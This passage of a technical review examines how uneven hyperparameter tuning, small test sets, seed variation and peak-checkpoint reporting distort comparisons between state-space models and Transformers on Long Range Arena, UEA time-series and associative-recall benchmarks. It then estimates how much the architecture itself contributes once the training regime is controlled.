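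For S4 on the converted data, the best settings were a learning rate of 0.01, a dropout rate of 0.2 and a width of 256. The learning rate is ten times the highest value tried for the Transformer, the dropout rate is twice the highest, and the Transformer's width was fixed at 128. The Transformer might not have gained from a wider search, since different architectures need different learning rates, but the eight trials could not test this. Gu and colleagues list the baselines' sweeps but only the best values for S4, so S4's search budget is unknown. They later asked readers to cite a newer set of Speech Commands results instead, partly because it had "much stronger baselines".

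Even closely related SSMs can change rank when another group tunes them. The LRU's developers tuned the width and state size of S5 and S4D, then retrained both. The averages below exclude the Image task, whose pictures they replaced with colour ones.

| Model | Published average | Retrained average | Path-X, published | Path-X, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | 87.4 | 85.1 | 98.6 | 96.0 |
| S4D | 84.2 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 97.5 |

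After retraining, S5's lead of 3.1 points became a deficit of 0.5. Architecture may explain part of the change in the averages, since the retrained models processed sequences only forwards on ListOps, Text and Retrieval. On Path-X they processed them in both directions, as in the original work, and the ranking still reversed. A difference of a few points between two SSMs on LRA is therefore weak evidence about their designs, particularly if only one of them was new when its authors tuned it.

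### Tuned baselines on small image sets

*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of properly tuning baselines in image classification. It compared eight methods for learning from very few images, published between 2017 and 2021, with an ordinary convolutional network trained with the standard classification loss. The comparison used six datasets, most with about 50 training images per class, and the final scores were averages over ten runs.

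The study ran 100 or 250 trials for each method and dataset, varying the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any method-specific settings. It chose the settings on a validation set and measured accuracy on separate test data. The original papers for three of the specialised methods had used a baseline with a similar set-up.

| Method and data | Baseline, as published | Baseline, tuned | Difference | Specialised method, tuned |
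|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks, CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 11.7 | 54.2 |
| Harmonic Networks, CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 58.2 | 6.0 | 56.5 |
| Full Convolution, ImageNet | 26.4 | 45.0 | 18.6 | 36.6 |

In the original papers, the three specialised methods led their baselines by roughly 5 to 8 points, but after tuning, all three trailed the baseline on the same kind of data. The baseline averaged 67.90% over the six datasets, behind only Harmonic Networks at 68.70%. The next best method averaged 64.92%.

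Tuning may not account for all of the differences in the table, because each group drew its own random subset of images and the training procedures differed. Brigato and colleagues also used a slightly harder test set than the original for CIFAR-10, which puts their baseline at a disadvantage. Their own runs on 500 CIFAR-10 images show the effect of tuning more clearly. The same network, trained on the same data, reached about 46% with a common default setting (a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001) and about 58% with the best combination of learning rate and weight decay.

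Tuning the learning rate alone would have missed much of this gain. Across the six datasets, the baseline's best learning rates differed by a factor of about 10, while its best weight decay ranged from 0.00041 to 0.018, a factor of 44. The defaults researchers had carried over from large datasets were too weak for such small ones. High learning rates tended to go with low weight decay, so a good value for one depended on the other. Some of the best combinations were close to settings at which training failed completely.

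The benchmark may slightly favour the baseline. Brigato and colleagues used preliminary runs of the baseline to decide how many trials to allow and how early to stop weak ones. Several specialised methods also had an additional setting to tune within the same number of trials, which made their search sparser. These advantages seem too small to explain an average lead of 3 points or more over seven methods, but they could matter for the 0.8-point gap between the baseline and Harmonic Networks.

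### Learning rates in recurrent models

Weak tuning mostly hurt the Transformer on LRA, but it can hurt recurrent models on associative recall. In this task, a model reads a list of pairs such as A 6, I 9, C 7 and must then answer 7 when it receives C. The pairs change between examples, so the model has to look them up in its input rather than memorise them during training. Earlier work by Arora and others (2023) concluded that recurrent models could solve a version with several queries only if their width was about equal to the sequence length.

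*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) repeated these experiments with a finer grid of learning rates. The study took more than 3,000 training runs and about 20,000 GPU hours. It trained models of six widths, each with three random seeds, on sequences of 64 to 512 symbols from a vocabulary of 8,192.

Two-layer attention models solved the task across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba, the SSM developed for language modelling, and Hyena, a model built on long convolutions, scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly at a few, some of which fell between the points of the earlier grid. With a suitable learning rate, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width. The earlier conclusion about Mamba was therefore largely due to the choice of learning rates.

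Giving every model the same learning-rate grid can put models that are sensitive to the learning rate at a disadvantage. Suppose one model learns only within a twofold range of learning rates, while another tolerates a tenfold range. A grid of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 always includes a rate that works for the second model. If the first model's range is equally likely to lie anywhere between those values on a logarithmic scale, the grid includes a rate that works for it with probability log₁₀ 2, or about 30%. A grid that doubles at each step always includes a working rate for both models. The LRU experiments used a doubling grid for learning rates.

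Okpekpe and Orvieto found the same pattern on a task that involved copying a whole string, where the choice between depth and width also mattered.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rotary encoding | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

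Researchers often match parameter counts to make a comparison fair. Here two versions of Mamba match the Transformer's parameter count equally well, but the deeper one fails at copying while the other copies perfectly. Someone who tried only the deeper version would have concluded that Mamba can't copy.

The narrow learning-rate window probably comes from repeated multiplication in the recurrence, which can make early inputs fade, though Okpekpe and Orvieto offer this as a hypothesis. Over 256 steps, a factor of 0.999 per step leaves 77% of the signal, 0.99 leaves 8%, and 0.9 leaves about two parts in a trillion. Small changes in these factors during training can therefore determine whether the model retains early inputs. DeltaNet, a newer recurrent model whose updates do not force this decay, was about as robust to the learning rate as a Transformer, but the tests covered only one-layer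 models with widths up to 256. Mamba2 was only slightly more stable than Mamba.

Better tuning didn't close every gap. Hyena still fell well short of attention at small widths. In one-layer models the ranking reversed, with Mamba recalling 99% of the pairs and attention only 2%, however wide the attention model was. No learning rate in the search fixed one-layer attention, but changing the architecture by adding a short convolution before its keys or values raised its recall to 99%.

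Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that Transformers and SSMs differ mainly in how easily they train and less in what they can represent. Their results support this for Mamba on two synthetic tasks. A model with a fixed-size state still cannot store arbitrarily long random strings. The results also do not measure how much the learning rate distorts comparisons in language modelling, which Okpekpe and Orvieto leave as the next step.

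### What papers report about tuning

Readers could allow for unequal tuning effort if papers described it. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language processing conference. While 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Without those details, readers can't tell how much tuning went into a score.

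Papers document baselines even less. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) reviewed 56 papers that used deep learning to predict or locate faults in programs, published at leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022.

| Information in the paper or its code | Proposed model | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
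| Discusses tuning | 73% | 22% |
| Gives the ranges searched | 25% | 6% |
| Gives the best settings | 7% | None |

These papers often came with code, but of the 36 repositories with usable code, three quarters lacked the code for the baselines, and only about one in seven included the code for tuning. Mukhtar and colleagues found several papers that mentioned a tuning method such as grid search but whose shared code contained only fixed hyperparameter values.

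Some of these groups may have tuned their baselines carefully and left it out for lack of space. Mukhtar and colleagues doubt that this is the general explanation, since tuning several deep networks on several datasets can take weeks and people usually mention that much work. They suspect that authors sometimes put much more effort into their own model. The survey covers a single field, so its percentages shouldn't be applied directly to papers on sequence models. The S4 paper, for instance, does give the ranges for its Speech Commands baselines.

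### Whether easy tuning is a merit

A defender of a model that wins with few trials could argue that tuning its rival more hides a real advantage. Most people who apply a model to new data can't run hundreds of trials. In the example above, someone with time for two trials should choose model A, even though B can reach a higher score with more tuning. On this view, a comparison after exhaustive tuning is relevant to few users.

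This argument is right about what users need, and the LRU is an example of a design change that makes tuning easier. Its developers trained three versions on colour CIFAR-10, each with nine choices for the starting magnitudes of the recurrence. The plain version scored between 81.9% and 87.9%. The version that kept the magnitudes below 1 and rescaled the inputs to match scored between 86.4% and 89.0%. The best result improved by 1.1 points and the worst by 4.5, so the change mostly benefits people who can't search for the best starting values. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because all the runs used a learning rate suited to a version with restricted magnitudes.

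A model's designers may have spent months learning which settings work before they ran the final trials, so a high score after little reported tuning doesn't show that the model is easy to tune. LRU needed little extra tuning partly because S5's developers had already found good widths and schedules for the same tasks. As Dodge and colleagues note, researchers usually can't measure how much past experience has narrowed the range of settings to search for a familiar model. This also applies to Transformers, which have had years of shared recipes in language and vision, though few were meant for reading a picture as 1,024 unrelated symbols.

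The best-of-n curve would measure ease of tuning directly. Researchers would fix the search range for each model in advance, draw settings at random, and plot the expected best score against the number of trials or the total computing time. A model that is easy to tune has a curve that starts high and soon levels off. In the example, A comes within one point of its ceiling after 9 trials, while B needs 34. The curve still depends on the ranges, so researchers need to publish them with it, and the ranges should be wide enough to include more than the settings already known to work well. Testing the models on a task not used to choose the ranges would make the result more convincing.

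This would take a lot of compute on LRA. Coser and colleagues' timings imply roughly 32 hours for one ListOps run, so 19 trials would occupy a graphics processor for about 25 days. Shorter runs could rule out the worst settings early, as in Brigato and colleagues' search, but that favours models that learn quickly at the start. On Pathfinder, accuracy sometimes rises only late in training, so such a search could discard the best settings.

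## Small test sets, random seeds and selection on test data

Two equally good models rarely get the same score. The test examples may happen to suit one of them, or one may have had a lucky training run. One model's designers may also have compared several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) on the test data and reported the best. These effects can produce gaps of a point or more on LRA and several points on smaller benchmarks.

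### Sampling error on LRA

Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of all possible examples correctly. On n randomly drawn test examples, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and lands within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. ListOps has 2,000 test items, so a model that scores 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000), or 1.1 points. Its true accuracy could easily be 58% or 62%. The last column below gives the standard error of the gap between two such models if their mistakes are unrelated.

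| Task | Test examples | Typical leading score | Error of one score | Error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 2,000 | 60 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Text | 25,000 | 87 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Retrieval | 17,437 | 91 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Image | 10,000 | 88 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Pathfinder | 20,000 | 94 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Path-X | 20,000 | 96 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The last column usually overstates the standard error of the gap between two models, because they tend to fail on many of the same examples. If exactly one model is right on a fraction d of the examples, and their scores differ by Δ, the standard error of the gap is √((d − Δ²) / n). If d were 20% on ListOps, this would be 1.0 point instead of 1.55. Calculating d requires both models' answers to every example, which a table of scores doesn't include.

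*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) lists ListOps scores of 59.6% for S4, 60.2% for the LRU and 61.0% for the paper's own model, PD-SSM. These scores differ by less than one standard error of the difference, so they don't establish a ranking. But on Text, the LRU leads S4 by 2.6 points, which is almost nine standard errors.

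Averaging over tasks reduces the error less than one might expect, because ListOps accounts for most of it. A leading model's average over the first five tasks has a standard error of about 0.24 points, and 84% of the variance comes from ListOps. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.34 points, or about 0.37 for the weaker models of 2020. BigBird's lead of 0.62 points over the ordinary Transformer is therefore less than two standard errors, so the original leaderboard didn't establish that its top model was better than the baseline.

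As with Performer's rerun, similar averages can hide real differences. PD-SSM averages 74.4% on the five tasks, and S7, another recent SSM, averages 73.9%. But PD-SSM is 9.3 points ahead on Image and behind on three of the other four tasks.

### EigenWorms and the UEA archive

Sampling error is much larger on the UEA archive, a collection of labelled time series from the University of East Anglia. Its EigenWorms data set records the movements of roundworms, which the model must classify as normal or as one of four kinds of mutant. According to *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018), each series has 17,984 time steps, more than a Path-X sequence, but the data set has only 259 of them.

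In *Log Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Walker, McLeod and colleagues (2024) set out a protocol that later papers reuse. They took the six longest data sets with more than 200 series, pooled the original training and test data, and split each pool at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They tuned every model on one fixed split, then reported its average test accuracy over five different splits.

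A 15% test share of 259 series is about 39, so each series accounts for 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. Walker and colleagues removed 23 duplicates, which leaves about 35 test series, or 2.9 points each. At 85% accuracy, the standard error on one such split is 6.0 points, compared with 3.2 on the archive's original test set of 128 series. Averaging over five splits reduces the error, but by less than five independent test sets would, because all the splits draw on the same 236 series. By a rough calculation, their test sets together contain only about 131 different series.

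The validation set is equally small. With 35 series, validation accuracy can take only 36 values, but a full grid over the listed options has 162 settings for the LRU and 1,458 for Mamba. Many settings must tie, so luck probably plays a large part in which one is selected. Series from the tuning split also reappear in the later test sets, so the final scores are not fully independent of the tuning.

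Terzić and colleagues trained only PD-SSM themselves. They copied these baselines and added the results that Rusch and Rus had published for LinOSS, an SSM based on oscillators. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs. Its last column averages the scores on only EigenWorms, Heartbeat and SelfRegulationSCP1, the three data sets on which every model scores above 70%.

| Model | EigenWorms | All six data sets | Three data sets above 70% |
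|---|---|---|---|
| LinOSS-IM | 95.0 ± 4.4 | 67.8 ± 2.0 | 86.2 |
| PD-SSM | 90.0 ± 5.7 | 67.0 ± 2.0 | 83.6 |
| Log-NCDE | 85.6 ± 5.1 | 64.3 ± 2.0 | 81.3 |
| S6 | 85.0 ± 16.1 | 62.0 ± 3.7 | 81.4 |
| S5 | 81.1 ± 3.7 | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 82.9 |
| LRU | 87.8 ± 2.8 | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 82.9 |
| Mamba | 70.9 ± 15.8 | 58.6 ± 3.0 | 75.9 |

LinOSS-IM leads PD-SSM by 0.8 points on average over the six data sets. Their averages over the other five data sets are identical without EigenWorms, so the whole lead comes from that data set, where the 5-point difference amounts to fewer than two worms per test set.

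The standard deviation of 16.1 for S6, the recurrent layer used in Mamba, is far larger than sampling error can explain. One run at about 55% and four at about 92% would give roughly this mean and deviation, so an occasional failed run may be the cause. The LRU's deviation of 2.8 is smaller than the 5.5 points expected from sampling error alone, which suggests that five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

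On the other three data sets, most of the models do little better than guessing. The seven models that Walker and colleagues tested score between 47.0% and 53.7% on two tasks with two classes, and between 21.5% and 34.4% on one with four. The entire 2.5-point lead of Log-NCDE, their proposed model, over S5 comes from these three data sets. On the rest, it trails S5 and the LRU by 1.6 points. Dropping data sets after looking at the results is a kind of selection, so this doesn't show that S5 is better. Log-NCDE's 34.4% on the four-class task may be a real improvement on guessing. Still, the overall ranking depends heavily on tasks that the models have barely learned.

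The deviations in the copied rows may not measure the same thing as those in the new row. Walker and colleagues changed the data split between runs. Terzić and colleagues describe their five runs as "random initializations", but also say they follow the earlier splits. If they used one split for all five runs, their deviations don't include variation between splits.

Older results on EigenWorms are noisier still. *Neural Rough Differential Equations for Long Time Series* (Morrill, Salvi and colleagues, 2020) reported 62.4 ± 12.1% over three runs for a neural controlled differential equation (NCDE), a model that treats the series as a continuous signal driving a differential equation. Walker and colleagues later obtained 75.0 ± 3.9% for the same kind of model. With so few runs, even this 12.6-point improvement in the baseline is less than two standard errors.

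EigenWorms is better suited to measuring speed, which doesn't depend on the size of the test set. *Faithful Embeddings of Irregular and Asynchronous Data for Online Log-NCDEs* (2026), which still tunes with a UEA protocol, reports that a newer model takes 0.009 seconds per training step, compared with 26.02 seconds for a standard NCDE.

### Variation between training runs

The formula for sampling error treats the trained model as fixed. Training again with another seed gives a different model, and a large test set does not reduce this variation between seeds.

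In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) trained the same document-retrieval model on two sets of examples, written with different prompts. They measured how often each version ranked the right document first across 15,000 queries. To estimate the error in the gap between the two scores, they used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the queries with replacement and recomputes the gap.

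| Seed | Lead of the first training set | 95% interval from resampling queries |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | −2.19 | −2.89 to −1.48 |
| 44 | +1.41 | 0.75 to 2.09 |

Each interval excludes zero, so either seed alone would have suggested a clear winner, but the two seeds favour different architectures. A third seed gave a gap of −0.26 points. The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.36 points, but the gap's standard deviation across the three seeds is about 1.8 points, five times as large.

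Habibullah and colleagues used eight seeds for their main comparison and resampled both the queries and the seeds. The gap was 45.33 points, with an interval from 44.25 to 46.41. Variation between runs can therefore reverse a 2-point difference while barely changing a 45-point one.

Variation between random seeds can be about as large as the uncertainty from a small test set. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of sentence representations for ancient languages, found standard deviations across three seeds of 0.013 to 0.029 on scores between 0 and 1, about as large as the half-widths of its bootstrap intervals.

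If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and k the number of seeds, the error of an average score is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n + σ² / k)

Using more seeds reduces only the error due to variation between training runs. Terzić and colleagues averaged their LRA scores over three seeds, but the standard error on ListOps still can't fall below about 1.1 points, because every run uses the same 2,000 test items.

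On LRA, Coser and colleagues measured the variation over five seeds for Image and Pathfinder. The Transformer trained from scratch had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on Image and 0.3 on Pathfinder. After self-pretraining, these rose to 1.2 and 0.4. When they kept only some of the pretrained weights, the deviation reached 2.4 points on Image, so that model's average of 51.5% can't be distinguished from the 50.3% of training from scratch. Freezing attention raised the Image score by 3.2 points, which is much larger than the standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4.

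Coser and colleagues ran ListOps, Text and Retrieval with one seed each, citing the compute required and the low variation on the other two tasks. This is a weak justification for ListOps, which has the smallest test set. The Transformer scored 40% on ListOps with and without trainable attention, but equal scores on 2,000 items are compatible with a true difference of up to about 3 points.

### Peak accuracy on the held-out data

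Coser and colleagues evaluate on the public held-out split, as earlier LRA work did, and report the peak accuracy reached during training, as Amos and colleagues did. This peak is biased upwards because accuracy fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, and the highest value includes a favourable fluctuation. The best of n tuning trials is biased upwards for the same reason.

Suppose two models both level off at 70% test accuracy, but one fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the other with 1.5. If training yields the equivalent of 20 independent checkpoints, the best one is expected to score about 1.87 standard deviations above 70%. Reporting each model's best checkpoint would then give about 70.6% for the steadier model and 72.8% for the other, a gap of 2.2 points between equally good models. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the bias is usually smaller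 than the number of checkpoints suggests.

Peak reporting also favours a model that overfits late in training. If its held-out accuracy rises to 70% and then falls to 65%, peak reporting records 70%, even though users would need separate validation data to know when to stop training. On LRA this should help the Transformer trained from scratch, which overfits badly on Image. The bias is therefore unlikely to have created the 22-point gain that Coser and colleagues found from pretraining on that task, and may have slightly reduced it.

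Selection on test data is hard to avoid on the Text task because the task has no official validation set. Tay and colleagues reported each model's best result across four input lengths, and they may well have used the test reviews to choose it. They treated all eleven models the same way, so this probably raised the scores more than it changed the ranking.

Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another. *ItColBERT* (2026), which describes a search model for Italian text, does this on a benchmark with only 200 queries. It uses half of the queries to choose the checkpoint and the other half for the reported score. The released model scored 0.3890 on the held-out half and 0.4008 on all the queries, a difference well within the benchmark's standard error of 0.02 to 0.03. There was little selection bias to correct, since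 the first round had only five checkpoints to choose from. Splitting a test set in half increases the sampling error by a factor of √2. On Text, which has 25,000 reviews, the error would rise from 0.21 points to only 0.30.

### Which differences are large enough to rank

The LRA errors below include only sampling error over the first five tasks, so they are lower bounds. The UEA errors come from the published deviations over five runs, treated as independent, and are probably also too small.

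| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRA: BigBird over the Transformer, 2020 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| LRA: regularised Transformer over MEGA | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| LRA: regularised Transformer over S4 | 1.50 | 0.34 | 4.4 |
| LRA: Transformer with and without regularisation | 20.71 | 0.35 | 59 |
| UEA: LinOSS-IM over PD-SSM | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| UEA: Log-NCDE over S6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
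| UEA: LinOSS-IM over Mamba | 9.2 | 1.6 | 5.7 |

The regularised Transformer's lead over S4 is borderline. The error would rise from 0.34 to about 0.72 points if each task's score also varied by 1 point between seeds, which is close to what Coser and colleagues measured for the pretrained Transformer on Image. The lead would then be only about twice the error. LRA averages within a point of each other should count as ties, as should UEA averages within about 2.5 points.

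The 20-point changes on LRA are too large to be noise, and so is S4's 18-point lead over Mamba in the scores that Terzić and colleagues list. But gaps this large may still come from the training regime.

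## What the architecture still contributes

To separate the effect of an architecture from that of its training regime, researchers need at least four scores, covering both architectures under both regimes. If S and T are the scores of S4 and the Transformer, and 1 and 2 the regimes, the interaction, or change in the gap between the models, is

I = (S₁ − T₁) − (S₂ − T₂)

### Two-by-two calculations

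Amos and colleagues compared training from scratch with self-pretraining, and Miralles-González and colleagues compared training with and without measures against overfitting. A negative gap means the Transformer is ahead.

| Comparison | S4's lead, first regime | S4's lead, second regime | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues, six tasks | 11.81 | 0.54 | 11.27 |
| Amos and colleagues, without Path-X | 11.84 | 0.07 | 11.77 |
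| Miralles-González and colleagues, five tasks | 19.05 | −1.50 | 20.55 |

Averaging over the regimes would hide this. In the first row, S4's lead isn't close to 6 points under either regime, but its average lead is 6.2. The average gain from pretraining is 6.3, so the averages make architecture and training look equally important.

The interaction in the first row is positive on all six tasks, from 7.7 points on Path-X to 16.8 on Pathfinder, so no single task produces it. S4 had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the interaction, since pretraining removed 46% of the Transformer's errors and only 5% of S4's.

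Both groups copied S4's first-regime scores from its designers, who used their own code and settings. This probably matters little, because Amos and colleagues retrained S4 on Image and Text and came within a point of the published scores. The choice of Transformer matters more. Replacing the weaker Transformer in the last row with Amos and colleagues' larger from-scratch one, which scored 72.19%, reduces the interaction from 20.55 to 13.34 points. An estimate of 11 to 13 points is therefore safer than 20.

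The interaction also depends on model size. On Image, it is 10.3 points with 3 million parameters but only 3.8 with 100,000, so most of S4's lead remains in the smallest models.

### Inductive bias and data efficiency

Miralles-González and colleagues argue that S4 gains only a little from better training because its inductive biases make it data-efficient, not because it is better at modelling long-range dependencies.

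Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, the first version of their work on smoothness and locality, prove that one attention layer with N heads and enough features can represent any SSM layer with N channels. S4's lead over a large enough Transformer must therefore come from which functions it learns from limited data, since the Transformer can represent any function that S4 can.

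SSMs differ in their inductive biases. Mamba adjusts how much it remembers at each step based on the current input. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, list its LRA average as 66.59%, 19.5 points below S4 and 7.7 below the rotary Transformer that Amos and colleagues trained from scratch. They show that a single large input can make Mamba's recurrent layer forget almost everything before it. This is useful in language, where a few words carry much of the meaning, but there is little reason for pixels of one colour to erase the memory of the rest of an image.

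Yu and Erichson's modified layer averages 87.71%. It splits the features into blocks that each select separately what to retain, and adds a term that doesn't depend on the input. It also uses complex numbers, which let the state oscillate as it fades. In one configuration on CIFAR-10 pictures read pixel by pixel, accuracy was 87.2% with all these changes, 81.5% without the added term and 53.8% with real numbers instead of complex ones. Yu and Erichson also lowered the learning rates of the parameters that control the step size, so not all of the 21-point gain over Mamba can be credited to architecture. The Mamba scores match those that Terzić and colleagues copied from an earlier paper, so the two tables probably use results from the same training runs.

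Accuracy on a fixed training set measures data efficiency only indirectly. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, instead searched for the smallest training set from which each model could learn a task,

N* = min {N : min_φ L_val(φ; D_N) ≤ ε}

where D_N is a training set of N examples, L_val the validation loss and φ one of 15 combinations of learning rate and random seed. The threshold ε was 0.0001. In the main task, the model adds up a list of numbers modulo m. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5, the answer is 0.

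When the training data contained only the final answers, single-layer recurrent models learned from orders of magnitude fewer examples than a six-layer Transformer, which failed on all but the easiest versions of the task. The recurrent models update a running total at each step and can reuse the same update for lists of any length. Little of what the Transformer learned at one length carried over to others.

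But the advantage depended on the form of supervision. The running totals in the example are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. With m = 5 and a maximum length of 20, the Transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it learned to write out these totals after reading the whole list, but about 2 million when it had to give each total next to its input. The recurrent models were an LSTM (an older recurrent network) and an SSM whose state matrix changes with the input. They did better with the second format, because writing out the totals afterwards requires them to recall the whole list. The experiment supports the idea that recurrence can reduce the data needed, but it doesn't test S4's particular inductive biases.

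### Small convolutions on LRA

Miralles-González and colleagues tested how much a preference for nearby positions could achieve on its own by training networks in which each layer combined only neighbouring positions. A kernel of width 5 covers a position and two neighbours on each side. The networks had four layers for Text and Retrieval and six for the other tasks.

| Kernel width | Text | Retrieval | Image | ListOps | Pathfinder |
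|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.96 | 90.32 | 46.63 | 45.24 | 51.80 |
| 11 | 90.56 | 90.41 | 64.47 | 50.59 | 51.56 |
| 31 | 89.33 | 89.46 | 79.84 | 52.93 | 51.20 |
| 61 | 85.41 | 89.04 | 83.62 | 52.73 | 72.28 |
| MEGA, for comparison | 90.43 | 91.25 | 90.44 | 63.14 | 96.01 |

Four layers with kernels of width 5 give each position access to 17 bytes, or about three English words. A classifier that combines these short spans scores 88.96% on film reviews of up to 4,000 bytes, above S4's published 86.82%. Accuracy on the reviews eventually falls as the kernels get wider. On Image, the model with the widest kernel comes within 7 points of MEGA.

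ListOps and Pathfinder are the main exceptions. Accuracy on ListOps stops rising at about 53%, 10 points below MEGA, and accuracy on Pathfinder stays near chance until the kernel size reaches 61. Vertically adjacent pixels are 32 places apart in the sequence, so even this kernel needs two layers to connect them.

Zimerman and Wolf found that accuracy fell on Image, Text, ListOps and Pathfinder when they restricted their modified attention to shorter and shorter blocks. This is still compatible with short overlapping windows being enough for Text, because the drop probably came from cutting the sequence into separate pieces. Their blocks didn't overlap, so information could never cross a block boundary inside the attention layers. Neighbouring convolution windows do overlap, so each layer extends the reach of the previous one.

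### Smoothness and locality in attention

If S4's preferences explain its lead, adding them to a Transformer should raise the Transformer's score from scratch. Zimerman and Wolf did this by changing how attention computes its weights:

weights = AP(softmax(e^(−αD) ⊙ QKᵀ/√d))

QKᵀ/√d contains the usual match scores between queries and keys, D contains the distances between positions, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The exponential factor shrinks the scores of distant positions towards zero. If two positions both have a match score of 4 but one is so far away that its score shrinks almost to 0, the nearby one receives about e⁴, or 55, times as much weight. Average pooling (AP) then averages each weight with its neighbours. Each head has a different α, and the first has α = 0, so its scores don't shrink with distance. The change adds no trainable parameters.

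The modified Transformer averages 73.99% over the five tasks other than Path-X, compared with 54.39% for the 2020 Transformer and 59.24% for a rerun in the same table. It closes about 60% of the gap between the rerun and S4. The largest improvement is on Image, from 42.94% to 70.44%.

Zimerman and Wolf tested the two changes separately on four tasks, using a version that needs less compute and is restricted to blocks of 128 positions. Locality alone gave 63.16%, smoothness alone 66.00% and both together 68.52%. The form of the distance preference also mattered. ALiBi's distance penalty gave only 56.47%, and adding it to smoothing lowered the result from 66.00% to 59.92%.

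Part of the remaining gap may arise because the modified Transformer reads only forwards, while the updated S4 receives information from both directions. A test on handwritten digits also suggests that S4 has advantages beyond locality. S4 leads the ordinary Transformer by 0.73 points when the pixels arrive row by row, and by 0.80 when a fixed shuffle scrambles their order. The shuffle separates neighbouring pixels, so a preference for nearby elements in the sequence should help much less. However, both models' scores come from the S4 paper, and a difference in tuning could account for such small gaps.

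### Positional encodings under the same training

Even with better training, some Transformers perform better than others. Miralles-González and colleagues applied their measures against overfitting to Transformers with three positional encodings. A learned encoding gets its position vectors from training, while a sinusoidal encoding computes them with a fixed formula that uses waves of different frequencies.

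| Task | Learned | Sinusoidal | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 41.30 | 47.55 | 62.90 |
| Text | 64.49 | 88.47 | 90.33 |
| Retrieval | 83.31 | 87.06 | 90.80 |
| Image | 67.87 | 85.52 | 88.15 |
| Pathfinder | 90.48 | 92.81 | 96.28 |
| Average | 69.49 | 80.28 | 85.69 |

The averages span 16.20 points under one training regime, more than the 11.81-point lead Amos and colleagues found for S4 over the rotary Transformer trained from scratch. With learned encodings, the Transformer scores 64.49% on Text, almost the same as the 2020 model's 64.27%, even though it also trained on masked prediction. Learned encodings don't initially represent position 2,000 as next to 2,001, a relation that the other two encodings build in.

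Most of rotary encoding's lead over sinusoidal encoding comes from ListOps. Miralles-González and colleagues used the same settings for all three versions, and tuning each one separately might narrow the differences. The rotary version is the only one they trained without the measures, so nobody can calculate from these results how encoding and regime interact.

### When built-in structure becomes redundant

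Some of S4's structure becomes unnecessary with better training. Miralles-González and colleagues applied their measures against overfitting to gMLP, a network that combines positions through filters as long as the sequence. Training sets every filter weight, and the architecture does not require distant weights to fade or tie them to a recurrence. gMLP averaged 85.98%, ahead of S4 (84.19%) and S5 (84.61%) in the same experiments.

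gMLP's filters could take any shape, but on most tasks each layer had only two different filters, shared across 256 features. This sharing also limits overfitting, so the experiment shows that a good model can do without fading filters, but not that it can do without restrictions. Miralles-González and colleagues report no gMLP score without the measures. Fu and colleagues' free filters trailed S4 by 16.6 points when trained without their regulariser, which suggests that gMLP might also have struggled.

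Amos and colleagues tested a plainer recurrent model, the diagonal linear RNN. Its state follows

xₙ = Λxₙ₋₁ + uₙ𝟏,  yₙ = Cxₙ

where Λ is diagonal and 𝟏 is a vector of ones, so every part of the state evolves separately. The model drops S4's special form for A and its step-size calculation. Amos and colleagues trained both models on ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X, once with the starting values that the models' designers recommend for long sequences and once with random ones.

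| Model and starting values | From scratch | Self-pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, recommended | 82.85 | 84.47 | 1.62 |
| Diagonal RNN, recommended | 77.33 | 83.37 | 6.04 |
| S4, random | 74.33 | 82.75 | 8.42 |
| Diagonal RNN, random | 55.00 | 80.47 | 25.47 |

With the recommended starting values, pretraining shrinks S4's lead over the simpler model from 5.5 points to 1.1. The range across all four versions falls from 27.9 points to 4.0. The diagonal RNN with random starting values changes the most. It scored at chance on Path-X when trained from scratch and reached 94.59% after pretraining.

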